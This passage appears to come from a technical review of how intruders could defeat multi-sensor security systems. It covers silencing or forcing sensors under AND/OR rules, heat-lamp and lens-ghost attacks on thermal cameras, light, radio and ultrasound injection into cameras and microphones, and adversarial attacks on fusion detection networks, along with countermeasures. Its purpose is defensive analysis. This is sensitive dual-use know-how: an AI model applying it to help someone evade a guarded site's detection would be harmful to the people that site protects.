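Silencing one sensor turns the OR pair into a single sensor, which still detects 90 per cent of intruders. The AND pair stops working, because it raises an alarm only when both sensors detect an intruder. The 2-of-3 system becomes an AND pair, which detects 81 per cent, and silencing a second sensor disables it.

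Forcing a sensor to fire does the most damage under OR, where the alarm never stops and the guards can learn nothing from it. The AND pair becomes a single sensor, and its false alarms rise from about one a week to 14 a day. The 2-of-3 system becomes an OR pair, and its false alarms rise from about three a week to 29 a day. Its probability of detection rises too, so the attack suits an intruder who wants the guards to lose faith in the system first, not one who wants to get in at once.

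If a system raises an alarm when at least $k$ of its $n$ sensors fire, an attacker can prevent every alarm by silencing $n-k+1$ sensors, or cause a constant alarm by forcing $k$ of them to fire. These two numbers add up to $n+1$, so a site cannot make both attacks harder without adding sensors. With three sensors, the number an attacker must silence and the number they must force to fire can be 1 and 3, 2 and 2, or 3 and 1.

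An attacker could also target the AND/OR setting itself, since changing OR to AND would mean having to hide from only one of the two sensors. According to *UFC 4-021-02NF*, staff can switch some sensors between AND and OR from the dispatch centre, but some facilities, such as secure rooms for classified intelligence, should disable this feature.

An attacker who controls a sensor's software could also make it report the opposite of what it detects. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2013) proved that when identical sensors send yes-or-no reports to a central computer, the reports carry no information once half the sensors are reversed in this way. With the figures above, a randomly chosen sensor would report an intruder with probability $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1=0.5$ if there was one, and $0.5\times0.01+0.5\times0.99=0.5$ if there was not.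 The computer could only guess from how often intrusions usually happen.

This limit assumes that the computer does not know which sensors are compromised. A site with one seismic sensor and two cameras may have good reason to distrust one of them in particular. Most physical attacks also cannot make a sensor report the exact opposite of the truth. If compromised sensors only suppress detections and never invent them, the equation in Kailkhura and colleagues implies that an attacker would have to control every sensor to remove all information. A fixed AND rule fails with far fewer compromised sensors because it does not use the remaining information.

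### When sensors fail together

These calculations all assume that the sensors' errors are independent. Official guidance sometimes assumes this too. In an example with a fibre-optic fence sensor and a buried cable, *UFC 4-021-02NF* calculates that 0.25 per cent of intruders would evade both, which follows if each sensor independently misses 5 per cent ($0.05\times0.05$). It calls this an academic example based on convenient figures, and tells designers to consider conditions at the actual site.

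If two sensors each miss an intruder with probability $q$ and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the probability that both miss is

$$q^2+\rho\,q(1-q)$$

If two sensors each miss an intrusion with probability $q=0.1$, the probability that both miss it is 1 per cent if the misses are independent. It is 10 per cent if the misses always coincide, and the second sensor then adds nothing to an OR rule, which raises an alarm when either sensor detects the intrusion.

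Suppose fog blinds both a visible and a thermal camera on 5 per cent of nights, and on other nights each independently misses about 5.3 per cent of intruders. Each camera still detects 90 per cent of intruders over the year, so testing them separately throughout the year would show nothing unusual. But about 5.3 per cent of intruders get past both, more than five times the 1 per cent expected if the cameras' misses were always independent. This average assumes that intruders choose their nights at random, whereas an intruder who waits for fog will evade both cameras.

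Sensors can also share a component. A patent document from the European Patent Office describes an earlier design in which one microphone detects both the sound of breaking glass and the low-frequency pressure wave produced as the glass flexes. An attacker can therefore remove both signals by blocking the microphone.

The US Department of Energy's *Complementary Intrusion Detection Sensors* calls sensors complementary if each makes up for the other's weaknesses in detection, nuisance alarms and vulnerability to defeat. Visible and thermal cameras complement each other in darkness, but a solid wall blocks both. A seismic sensor adds more protection than a second camera against someone hiding behind a wall, even if it is less accurate.

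An attacker can try to make several sensors fail together, whereas the usual case for fusion assumes that they fail separately. Kim and Ghosh, for example, write that sensors may suffer different kinds of corruption, but not at the same time, and that a physical attack on one device need not affect the others.

Separate success rates against two sensors are not enough to calculate how often an intruder will evade both. Suppose an intruder has one disguise for the visible camera and another for the thermal camera, and each works half the time. If their successes are unrelated, both will work together 25 per cent of the time. If they work at the same distances and angles, both could work together as much as 50 per cent of the time.

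### What fusion adds and what it costs the attacker

A system with several sensors has to determine which of their reports belong together, and an attacker may be able to disrupt that step even if every sensor correctly detects whether a person is there. A European patent document describes a PIR sensor and a microwave sensor combined under an AND rule, which triggers an alarm only when their detections overlap in time. If one detection arrives too late, there is no alarm, even though both sensors have correctly detected the intruder.

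Alignment matters for a similar reason. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars, describes late fusion that matches a LiDAR box to a camera box if they overlap enough. The usual measure is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two identical boxes are offset sideways by a third of their width, this ratio is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, any greater offset makes the software treat one person as two objects, each reported by only one sensor. Under an AND rule, neither would raise an alarm. Cameras fixed to the same pole should stay aligned better than sensors on a moving car, but any error may last until the next inspection.

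Cueing creates a one-way dependence between sensors. If an attacker silences the seismic sensor that aims a camera, the camera may still work perfectly but record an empty stretch of fence.

Fusion also makes the attacker's job harder. A disguise meant to fool both a visible and a thermal camera has to have the right appearance and the right temperature. In driving tests with digital attacks, Wang and colleagues found that camera–LiDAR detectors usually withstood an attack on one input better than detectors that had only that input. Their result supports fusion in general, but they did not test thermal cameras or people trying to avoid detection at a guarded site.

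An attack on one sensor may make its readings conflict with those of the others, which a consistency check can detect. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, a 2025 thesis, describes a related defence in which a central computer gives each sensor a reputation score based on its past reports and uses the scores to limit the influence of sensors suspected of sending false reports.

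| Aspect | With one sensor | With several sensors | Who benefits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entry points | One input and the software that reads it | Every input, the links between them and the fusion software | Attacker |
| Timing and alignment | No other sensor to match | Reports may have to agree in time and position | Attacker, especially under AND |
| Cueing | None | Silencing one sensor can stop another from looking | Attacker |
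| Dominant sensor | All decisions depend on one sensor | Most decisions may still depend on one sensor | Attacker who knows which one it is |
| Physical constraints | A disguise has to work in one modality | A disguise may have to work in several at once | Defender, except under AND |
| Disagreement | No other report to compare | Conflicting reports may reveal the attack | Defender, if the system checks for them |

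Researchers have studied the extra entry points much less than the sensors. Of the 48 driving studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, 41 altered sensor inputs and only six attacked the fusion stage. Some of the others recommended fusion as a defence without testing it against the attack they had demonstrated. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers on robots and other machines that act in the physical world, also lists the fragility of multimodal fusion among the field's overlooked problems. Guarded sites use a wider variety of sensors and decision rules than cars do, so the driving literature leaves even more of these sites' possible weaknesses untested.

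## Falsifying what a sensor measures

In a signal injection attack, the attacker sends energy such as light, heat, sound or radio waves into a sensor to make it report something false. By contrast, a camera correctly records a printed patch like the one Thys and colleagues tested, and the mistake happens later, in the object detector.

*Sensor Security* (2022), a survey of these attacks, describes an attacker who injects a signal into a sensor without opening the device or touching its software. A sensor's output follows its input over a limited range and then levels off, or saturates. A weak injected signal can shift the reading to another believable value, while one that saturates the sensor stops it from measuring anything. The survey's examples include a 2016 attack that aimed infrared light at an optical sensor in an infusion pump, a machine that delivers drugs to patients.

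The fusion software then receives data in the right format, with the right time stamp and from the right device. Encrypting or digitally signing the video does not help, because the picture is already false when the camera encrypts or signs it. A tamper switch will not trigger either, since nobody has opened the housing. Khan and colleagues point out that each stage of a self-driving car's software relies on the output of the stage before it. A surveillance system works in much the same way, so it is unlikely to detect a false reading unless another sensor contradicts it or the reading is implausible in itself.

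### Three weaknesses in thermal cameras

*The Heat is On*, presented by Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in 2026, is the most detailed study of signal injection against a sensor common at guarded sites, the thermal camera. Earlier attacks on thermal cameras mostly relied on what the intruder wore, such as hot or cold patches. Bhupathiraju and colleagues instead put a cheap heat lamp in the camera's view. They tested three commercial cameras and focused on their use in self-driving cars and drones. They assumed an attacker who can read the camera's manual and experiment on a similar camera, but knows nothing about the neural network that analyses the images.

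The first weakness is in equalisation, the step that turns the detector's raw readings into a picture. A raw thermal image can have more than 16,000 levels, and the finished picture has 256. The simplest method stretches the range between the coldest and hottest points evenly over the available levels:

$$I_{eq}=\alpha\,\frac{I-I_{min}}{I_{max}-I_{min}}\times 255$$

Here $I$ is a pixel's raw value, $I_{min}$ and $I_{max}$ are the lowest and highest values in the image, and $\alpha$ is a constant for the camera. Suppose temperatures in a scene range from 10 °C to 40 °C, and a person at 34 °C stands in front of a wall at 20 °C. If raw values are proportional to temperature and $\alpha$ is 1, the person is 119 levels brighter than the wall. If something at 130 °C enters the view, the difference shrinks to 30 levels, although neither the person nor the wall has changed.

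Many cameras use plateau equalisation to avoid this loss of contrast. The camera counts how many pixels have each value, clips any peak above a set limit and redistributes the excess. If no peak reaches the limit, the camera clips nothing and the method behaves like the formula above. This happens even without an attack. In three public thermal datasets, between 19 and 61 per cent of images had no peak above one typical limit.

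The lamp reduced the brightness of a pedestrian's pixels by 91 per cent when it was 2 metres from the camera, and by 50 per cent at 20 metres. The pedestrian's position made no difference, because $I_{max}$ applies to the whole image. Without the lamp, three object detectors found a pedestrian 5 to 12 metres away outdoors at night at least 96 per cent of the time. With the lamp on, they missed the pedestrian every time on two of the cameras. On the third, which may use a different equalisation method, the best detection rate was 46 per cent at 5 metres and 26 per cent at 12. The result for one of the first two cameras is less impressive because the researchers had set its limit high enough to make the equalisation linear.

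Calibration is the second weakness. The pixels of a thermal camera drift as its temperature changes, so it works out a new correction for each pixel every few minutes. Cameras on vehicles often calculate the correction from a running average of the scene:

$$A_t = w\,I_{new} + (1-w)\,A_{t-1}$$

$A_t$ is the average after the latest image, $I_{new}$ is the pixel's value in that image, and $w$ is the weight of the new image. This works on a moving car because real objects soon leave each pixel and average out, but a hot object that stays in the same part of the image does not. With $w=0.2$, roughly the value that fitted one of the cameras, such an object reaches 67 per cent of its full effect on the average after five updates and 89 per cent after ten.

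The camera then subtracts the object's heat as if it were drift. Once the object has gone, the subtraction leaves a dark patch of the same shape until the next calibration. If the heat source has a human outline, a detector may report a pedestrian minutes after the attacker has removed the source. In tests on a car travelling at 40 km/h, these false pedestrians had an attack success rate of at least 91.8, 83.6 and 55.1 per cent on the three cameras. The abstract's figure of 91 per cent describes the most vulnerable camera.

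The third weakness is reflection inside the lens, which bright sources cause in any camera. In an ordinary camera the reflections usually take the shape of the aperture, but the lenses and circular apertures of thermal cameras preserve the shape of the source. A hot object at $(x_s,y_s)$ in the image produces a fainter "ghost" at $(2x_o-x_s,\;2y_o-y_s)$, directly opposite across the optical centre $(x_o,y_o)$. With a human-shaped source 2 metres from a stationary camera, all three detectors reported a false pedestrian in every test. When the camera moved slowly towards the source, the attack's success rate fell to 76 per cent for one detector and below 30 per cent for the other two.

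### Adding a visible-light camera

Bhupathiraju and colleagues also tested whether an undisturbed visible-light camera would correct these errors. They took paired visible and thermal images from a public driving dataset and added copies of the three effects to the thermal images only. They tested two RGB-T (visible–thermal) detectors, one that used early fusion and another, DAMSDet, that used mid fusion.

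| Weakness | Measure | Three thermal-only detectors | Early fusion | Mid fusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equalisation | Pedestrian mAP | Fell from 0.30–0.73 to below 0.1 | Fell by 0.80 | Fell by 0.31 |
| Calibration | Highest ASR for a false pedestrian | 91–100% | 69.7% | 56.4% |
| Lens | Highest ASR for a false pedestrian | Over 99% | 91.1% | 98.0% |

Both fusion models started with a pedestrian mAP of at least 0.94. The early-fusion model lost most of that accuracy under the equalisation attack, even though its visible images still showed the pedestrians. The second camera gave better protection against the calibration patches but very little against lens ghosts, which Bhupathiraju and colleagues attribute to the ghosts' brightness. DAMSDet is especially vulnerable because it prioritises thermal features when the visible image is likely to be poor, such as at night.

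The paper's summary figures are rougher than these results. The abstract gives a mAP drop of 50 per cent for pedestrian detection and 45 per cent for fusion models. In the detailed results, every thermal-only detector lost at least two-thirds of its score, and the two fusion models' losses differed too much for a single figure to describe either well. Two of the thermal-only detectors also performed poorly before the attack, scoring 0.30 and 0.35.

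None of these tests used late fusion. A site that analysed each camera separately and combined the results with an OR rule would keep the visible-light camera's own detections. That might be enough to defeat the equalisation attack in daylight, but probably not on a dark night, when the site most needs the thermal camera. The OR rule would also pass on every false pedestrian.

### Fixed thermal cameras and the countermeasures

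The calibration attack probably does not work on most surveillance cameras. Bhupathiraju and colleagues say that these more often calibrate with a shutter, which briefly covers the detector so that every pixel faces the same surface. Heat from outside cannot leave its outline in a correction calculated while the shutter is closed. The lens attack also looks difficult. In the tests the source had to be within a metre or two of the camera, and the researchers estimate a range of about 4.5 metres for a source twice as wide. Many surveillance cameras are out of reach on a pole or a wall, and a lens hood can reduce the reflections. A hood narrows the field of view, which may be acceptable on a surveillance camera but not on a car.

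The equalisation attack is the more serious problem for a fixed site. A surveillance camera also has to fit a wide range of temperatures into a limited number of grey levels, and this attack worked from farther away than the other two. The heat source can be anywhere in view, and an attacker has more time to place it than at a roadside. But the source would be the brightest thing in the picture and everything else would suddenly darken, so an operator watching the thermal picture would probably notice. The study did not test a fixed surveillance camera, so how well the attack would work on one is uncertain.

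Bhupathiraju and colleagues also designed a countermeasure for each weakness. For equalisation, their software finds the sharp spike that a heat lamp adds to the histogram and excludes it from the calculation, so the lamp no longer sets the top of the range. With the lamp still beside a pedestrian, one detector then found the pedestrian in 96.3 per cent of images at 20 metres, 98.1 per cent at 15 metres and all of them at 10 and 5 metres. They report in the introduction that this reduces the mAP drop from 50 per cent to 4 per cent, but the section on defences gives only the detection rates. The method barely altered 565 other images with only natural heat sources, such as sunlight.

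The countermeasure for calibration stops updating a pixel's correction if the correction has risen for too many images in a row. This removed the false figure in a test on one camera. A real pedestrian who stood in view for five minutes remained detectable because small body movements kept interrupting the rise. The countermeasure for lens ghosts finds very hot areas and dims the pixels opposite them. It removed every ghost in the tests, and a human body is too cool to trigger it. It might also dim a real person standing opposite something hot, but the researchers do not report testing this.

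These results are encouraging for changes that need no extra sensor. However, the researchers tested the countermeasures only against the attacks they had designed them to stop. They did not test an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the countermeasure and tries to get around it.

### Light against visible-light cameras

The crudest way to attack a camera with light is to blind it. *Laser Safety Calculations for Imaging Sensors* describes surveillance cameras as highly susceptible to laser light, and *Estimation of Lens Stray Light* distinguishes temporary dazzle from permanent damage to the sensor. Blinding the whole picture takes a lot of light. *Invisible CMOS Camera Dazzling for Conducting Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* cites studies of infrared imagers in which the diameter of the saturated area grew with the cube root of the light's intensity, so doubling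 the diameter takes eight times the intensity. Software can easily detect the attack because a large part of the picture suddenly turns white.

Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, found a less obvious method. Most cameras today have a CMOS image sensor, which usually captures a picture one row after another (a rolling shutter). If a light shines at the camera for only part of that time, it brightens only the rows that are collecting light at that moment. The result is a bright stripe across an otherwise normal picture. The number of rows in the stripe is roughly

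$$N \approx \frac{t_{exp}+t_{on}}{\Delta t}$$

where $t_{exp}$ is the time for which each row collects light, $t_{on}$ is the length of the flash, and $\Delta t$ is the delay between one row and the next. Suppose the delay is 20 microseconds. In daylight, with an exposure of 1 millisecond, even an extremely short flash affects about 50 rows. At night, with an exposure of 20 milliseconds, it affects about 1,000, which is nearly all of a picture with 1,080 rows. Fine stripes therefore need a well-lit scene, and in the dark the attack becomes more like ordinary dazzle.

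The stripes disrupt object detectors more than their size suggests because detectors rely heavily on edges and other fine detail. Köhler and colleagues reproduced the effect on seven cameras, from cheap internet-connected models to semi-professional surveillance cameras. In partly simulated attacks on driving and surveillance video, well-chosen stripes hid up to 75 per cent of the objects that the detectors had previously found. Common measures of image distortion did not reveal the attack, but an addition to the detector's network could recognise it.

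The attacker needs a clear line of sight and accurate aim. Köhler and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot see the camera's picture, so the stripes land at random heights and the attacker cannot place them over a particular person. At a fence, the stripes would have to keep hiding the same intruder, and an average over many objects does not show how often they would do so.

### Radio interference with image sensors

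Radio waves can corrupt a camera's image without passing through the lens. The cable between the image sensor and its processor can act as an antenna, so a nearby transmitter adds a voltage to the signal. The attacker does not need a line of sight, because radio waves pass through many materials that block light. *GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues) demonstrated this attack on eight off-the-shelf camera systems and could control the position, width and number of glitches in the image.

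Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, measured how much such interference affects object detection. They produced translucent coloured bands on a CMOS sensor and ran six detectors on 93 street scenes. The mean average precision (mAP) of four versions of YOLO fell by 0.11 to 0.15, from about 0.8. Their recall, the share of real objects they found, fell from 71–77 per cent to 51–61 per cent. Faster R-CNN's recall hardly changed, falling from 74.2 to 73.5 per cent. The harm evidently depends on the detector as well as the camera.

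The experiment took place on a bench, with the scenes shown on a computer screen and the antenna about 5 centimetres from an exposed camera cable, so it is weak evidence about a sealed camera on a mast. An insider could perhaps hide a small transmitter beside a camera, but someone outside the fence would have to transmit from much farther away. Transmitters also interfere with the wireless links that carry alarms, and those links may be an easier target.

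Attackers have more control over CCD sensors, an older type that some surveillance cameras still use. A CCD sends the charge from each pixel in turn through a long analogue circuit. An attacker who varies the interference in step with this sequence can brighten or darken chosen pixels. Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used this in *GhostShot* to insert colour pictures of their choice under normal lighting, and confirmed the attack on 15 commercial CCD cameras. In one demonstration, fire-detection software reported a fire that did not exist. The attacker has to know the camera model, and either place a device next to the camera or use powerful directional equipment from farther away.

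*Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that complying with the usual interference standards is not sufficient protection. Those standards deal with accidental interference, and researchers have disrupted cameras that meet them. The paper proposes detecting such attacks with optically black pixels, which many image sensors already have. A cover keeps light off these pixels, so their readings should stay almost constant whatever the scene, and a jump probably has an electrical cause.

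If the interference has a probability $q$ of leaving one row's black pixels below the alarm threshold, and the rows are independent, it goes unnoticed over $r$ rows with probability $q^r$. With $q=0.9$ and 50 rows, that is about 0.5 per cent. In the best test, the method could be set to miss 2.7 per cent of attacks and give false alarms at the same rate. If that rate applies to single frames, a camera running at 30 frames a second would flag about 49 innocent frames every minute, so a site would have to wait for several flagged frames before acting. The tests again used distances of 20 centimetres or less.

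Radio interference could also affect more than one kind of sensor. The 2026 paper notes that one transmission can disrupt several devices at once, and Bhupathiraju and colleagues cite an experiment in which interference corrupted data from a thermal imaging sensor. A visible and a thermal camera in the same housing might therefore fail together. None of these studies tested such a pair, and the two cameras may well be sensitive to different signals.

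### Light and ultrasound against microphones

Research on microphone attacks has concentrated on voice assistants, because an injected command can trigger an action in a phone or a car. *Robust Sensor Fusion Algorithms Against Voice Command Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guan, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) reviews attacks that use ultrasound or lasers. Both work on MEMS microphones, the tiny silicon microphones in most smart devices.

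Ultrasound is too high-pitched for people to hear, but a microphone's circuits can turn it into an audible signal. An ideal microphone's output is proportional to the sound that reaches it. A real one also produces a small component proportional to the square of the sound. Suppose the attacker transmits an ultrasonic tone whose loudness follows a message $m(t)$, so that the sound is $(1+m)\cos\omega t$. Its square is

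$$(1+m)^2\cos^2\omega t=\tfrac12(1+m)^2+\tfrac12(1+m)^2\cos 2\omega t$$

The first term equals $\tfrac12+m+\tfrac12m^2$, which contains the message $m$ at its ordinary, audible pitch. The second term is at an even higher pitch, so the microphone's filter removes it. The recording then contains speech that was inaudible in the room.

A laser attack varies the brightness of a beam instead of the loudness of a tone, and the microphone responds to the changing light as if it were sound. Guan and colleagues report that Sugawara and colleagues injected commands into commercial voice assistants this way from more than 100 metres. The beam has to hit the microphone's opening and cannot hit every microphone in an array at once, so comparing the signals from several microphones is one possible defence. Ultrasound needs less precise aim. Researchers have extended its range to a large room, but some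 of the sound became audible in those experiments.

Neither type of attack offers an obvious way to hide an intruder. Injecting a signal adds sound to the recording but doesn't remove the intruder's footsteps. An attacker could more plausibly imitate breaking glass to cause a false alarm, or add enough noise to drown out the footsteps. The studies that Guan and colleagues review did neither, and an outdoor security microphone may be designed differently from one in a phone.

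In their own experiment, Guan and colleagues used a camera to check the microphone. Their network compares a spoken command with a picture of a road sign and rejects the command if the two do not match. Its accuracy fell from 99 per cent without an attack to 89.2 per cent under attack, and about one injected command in ten still got through. The comparison is easier on a road, where a "stop" command has a matching sign, than at a fence, where a sound may come from outside every camera's view and have no picture to match.

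### Motion sensors

Peer-reviewed evidence on signal injection against motion sensors is thin, even though these are among the most common alarm sensors. What an attacker could do to a PIR sensor has to be worked out mainly from its physics. The sensor's chip is pyroelectric, which means that it produces a current when its temperature changes:

$$i = p\,A\,\frac{dT}{dt}$$

Here $A$ is the chip's area, $p$ is a property of the material, and $dT/dt$ is the rate at which the chip's temperature changes. A steady temperature produces no current, however hot the source. This is why intruders have long moved slowly to evade these sensors. For the same reason, a heat lamp that has been on for an hour should have little effect on the sensor but still disturb the thermal camera beside it.

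The strength of a person's signal also depends on their contrast with the background. By the standard formula for thermal radiation, clothing at 30 °C gives off about 60 watts per square metre more than a wall at 20 °C, but only about 12 watts more than a wall at 28 °C, so the same person produces a signal about one-fifth as strong against the warmer wall.

Setting off a PIR sensor on purpose is much easier than hiding from it, because any change in the background infrared level can trigger it (*Multi-sensor Intrusion Detection System*, 2024). *Animation and Chirplet-Based Development of a PIR Sensor Array for Intruder Classification* (2016) combines several PIR sensors and analyses the shape of their signals to get more information. It describes outdoor use as difficult and reports that most PIR systems for detecting people have been limited to indoor use.

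Ultrasonic and microwave motion sensors send out a signal and analyse what comes back, which an attacker can try to imitate. The closest published test concerns parking sensors, which measure the distance to an obstacle from the echo of an ultrasonic pulse. In *SoundFence* (2021), researchers fixed such a sensor and an attacking device to a suitcase. When the suitcase was still, they could make the sensor report a steady distance of their choice. Most of the false distances also worked at walking pace, though bumps in the ground caused some failures. An alarm sensor is harder to attack in at least one respect, because the attacker has to reach it from across a room rather than from the same suitcase. It also usually detects movement instead of measuring distance, so these results are only a rough guide.

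A sensor that sends out its own signal can check for this kind of attack. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) proposes briefly switching the transmitter off. Genuine echoes should then fade, so a signal that continues must come from somewhere else. An attacker who listened to the transmitter and stopped transmitting just as quickly might escape detection. A PIR sensor cannot use this check because it has no transmitter.

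## Misleading the fused decision through one sensor

A heat lamp in front of a thermal camera leaves the visible-light camera beside it working normally. Under an OR rule, the clean picture often corrects the false one. A fusion network instead calculates a single answer from all its inputs together, and in some experiments an attack on one input made the network less accurate than a simpler network built without that sensor.

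### Why the clean sensor may not correct the error

Part of the explanation is how networks learn. Suppose a network adds a visible-light score to a thermal score and converts the total into a probability $p$ that a person is present. With the usual loss function for yes-or-no questions, both scores receive the same training signal, $p-y$, where $y$ is 1 if there is a person and 0 if not. At the start $p$ is about 0.5, so the signal has a size of about 0.5. If most of the training pictures show people in daylight, the visible-light half may soon push $p$ to 0.99 by itself. The signal then shrinks to 0.01, so the thermal half gets about one-fiftieth of its initial correction. The finished network performs well on ordinary pictures but relies mostly on the visible-light camera.

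The layers that combine the sensors then spread any error. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, a study of attacks on driving software, illustrate this with a small network that combines camera features $a_j$ and LiDAR features $b_k$ into fused features $c_i$:

$$c_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j+\sum_k v_{ik}\,b_k$$

Here $w_{ij}$ and $v_{ik}$ are weights that the network learned in training. If an attack changes the first camera feature by $\Delta$, each fused feature becomes

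$$c_i'=c_i+w_{i1}\Delta$$

Every fused feature that gives $a_1$ any weight is now wrong, although the LiDAR data are unchanged. The later layers receive only the sums, so they cannot simply subtract the false part.

The damage depends on the product of $w_{i1}$, which is how heavily the network uses a feature, and $\Delta$, which is how far the attacker can move it. The most informative sensor may be a good target because it usually has large weights. But a less informative sensor can be just as good a target if its features are easy to change.

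A third problem is that the visible and thermal pictures in a training set rarely contradict each other about whether somebody is there, because they show the same place at the same moment. Fog and darkness make one picture less useful, but they do not usually make it look like a clear view of an empty lawn. The network therefore sees few examples in which one sensor is clearly wrong and the other is right, so it has little chance to learn how to handle them.

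### Attacking one of two cameras

In *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested whether attacking one sensor could mislead a system that fuses visible-light and thermal cameras, the most common pair of sensors at guarded sites. They attacked MFNet, a mid-fusion network that labels every pixel of a street scene as a person, a car, background and so on (semantic segmentation). The dataset contained 1,569 pairs of images, about half taken at night.

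Their two white-box attacks were the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which RAND also used, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats FGSM in small steps and keeps the total change within a set limit. They measured accuracy by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each category, the area that the network labelled correctly is divided by the total area covered by either the network's labels or the true ones, and mIoU is the average across categories. The table gives the share of the original mIoU that remained when the attack could change each pixel by up to 10 or 40 levels on a 0–255 scale.

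| Input attacked | FGSM, 10 levels | FGSM, 40 levels | PGD, 10 levels | PGD, 40 levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible only | 42% | 35% | 53% | 29% |
| Thermal only | 55% | 34% | 55% | 33% |
| Both | 34% | 28% | 35% | 27% |

Attacking one camera caused most of the damage that attacking both did. When the visible camera was attacked, performance fell from 100 per cent to 41.9 per cent. The paper's text makes the effect sound smaller because it describes a fall "from 41.9% to 38.1%", which compares two strengths of attack.

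Even the percentages in the table overstate how well the network performed under attack. Background is one of the nine categories, so a network that labelled every pixel as background would have an average recall of one-ninth, or 0.111. Its mIoU could also be as high as 0.111, which is 29 per cent of MFNet's original score. When Yu and colleagues used PGD at 40 levels on the visible picture alone, the average recall was 0.117 and the mIoU was 0.108. The network probably missed almost everything except background, including people, even though the thermal picture was unaltered.

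At 10 levels, PGD did less harm to the visible input than FGSM did. PGD is normally the stronger attack, so this suggests that Yu and colleagues used too few steps or the wrong step size. A better-tuned attack might have done more damage.

These results apply most directly to an attacker who has broken into the network and can edit the video. In a thermal picture covering a range of 30 °C, 10 levels correspond to only about 1.2 °C, but the attack needs a separately chosen change at every pixel, which no coat could produce. The heat-lamp experiments by Bhupathiraju and colleagues are closer to what an intruder could do, and in those early fusion also failed to correct an altered thermal picture.

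Neither experiment tested a visible–thermal tracker. Trackers commonly search near the person's last known position and compare what they find with a stored description of the person. If a false reading from one camera moves the search area or gets into the stored description, the tracker may still be searching in the wrong place after the attack stops. But a tracker can also use the person's earlier movement to bridge a few bad frames. Yu and colleagues' single-frame results cannot show which effect would be larger.

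### Comparing fused and single-sensor models

Yu and colleagues also claim that their fused network was as vulnerable as a single-sensor one, but they report no test of a single-sensor network. Wang and colleagues made that comparison and found that fusion usually made the network less vulnerable. They built four versions of the YOLOv4 object detector and trained them from scratch on Waymo driving data, because a network already trained on photographs might have ignored the LiDAR data.

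Without an attack, early fusion had an mAP of 0.361 and late fusion 0.350, compared with 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for LiDAR alone. Wang and colleagues use the term "late fusion" for a form of mid fusion, because their design joins the two sensors' features and passes them to shared final layers.

When the attack could change the whole camera image, early fusion had the largest advantage over the single-sensor detectors. When the attack could change only the parts of the image containing cars, or only the LiDAR data, early and late fusion performed about equally well.

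The two papers' findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Yu and colleagues compared a fused network under attack with the same network before the attack. Wang and colleagues compared an attacked fused network with a single-sensor network under a similar attack. A fused network can lose most of its accuracy and still do better than a camera-only network that has lost nearly all of it.

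An experiment with sound and video shows both effects. In *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, Tian and Xu (2021) trained networks to recognise which of 11 musical instruments someone was playing. Their fused network extracted features from the sound and from one video frame, concatenated them and passed the result to a final layer. The table shows the fused network's accuracy on 104 test videos under a white-box FGSM attack.

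| Network | Sound attacked | Picture attacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fused, before the attack | 88% | 88% |
| Fused, under attack | 52% | 45% |
| Attacked input only, under attack | 0% | 12% |
| Other input only, unaffected | 82% | 60% |

When Tian and Xu attacked the picture, the fused network's accuracy fell from 88 to 45 per cent, the kind of loss Yu and colleagues reported. In line with Wang and colleagues' finding, this was still much better than the picture-only network's 12 per cent. But a sound-only network, which the attack could not affect, got 60 per cent right, so it would have been a better choice than the fused network in this case.

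The gap between the fused and picture-only networks was wider under PGD. When the attack altered only the sound, the fused network classified 14 of the 104 videos correctly, while the picture-only network classified 85 correctly. Random guessing would get about nine right. Tian and Xu found the same pattern on a larger and noisier set of videos showing 27 human activities, such as chopping wood. The fused network's accuracy fell from 72 to 6 per cent when PGD altered the sound, while a picture-only network scored 66 per cent.

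The comparison with an unaffected single-sensor network matters for a site that could analyse each sensor separately and apply an OR rule. If the fused network does worse under attack than the clean sensor would have done alone, fusion loses detections that the site could have kept. An OR rule also produces more nuisance alarms, so it is not preferable at every site.

The method of combining features also affected accuracy under attack. The FGSM attack on the sound reduced accuracy to 36 per cent when the network added the sound and picture features together, compared with 52 per cent when it kept them side by side. The attack on the picture reduced it to 45 per cent with either method. Tian and Xu suggest that more interaction between the inputs may make the fused network weaker, though they based this on five methods and one small dataset.

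A network can also seem robust because it barely uses the sensor under attack. Tian and Xu tested a published defence and found that attacking the sound reduced accuracy only from 84 to 82 per cent. Attacking the picture reduced it to 38 per cent, and attacking both reduced it to 37, so the network was relying almost entirely on the picture. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that early fusion was extremely resistant to LiDAR attacks on KITTI, another driving dataset, apparently because it made little use of the LiDAR. A good result against attacks on one sensor is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the other sensors have been attacked too.

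None of these tests involved an intruder. Tian and Xu edited sound files and video frames directly, and their clips usually showed the source of the sound. At a fence, a microphone is most useful when it picks up something out of the camera's view, and a network trained for that job might weigh its inputs differently. The results are still a good reason to measure what a fused alarm system does when one input is wrong.

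### Training against attacks on one sensor

Adversarial training, an obvious remedy, often made things worse when Wang and colleagues tried it on their detectors. The method gives the network the examples it lacked. Engineers attack the network repeatedly while it learns and train it to give the correct answer anyway. Wang and colleagues attacked either the camera or the LiDAR during training.

| Attack used in training | Early fusion, Waymo mAP | Early fusion, KITTI mAP |
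| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.361 | 0.478 |
| Anywhere in the camera picture | 0.200 | 0.411 |
| Any LiDAR point | 0.301 | 0.398 |
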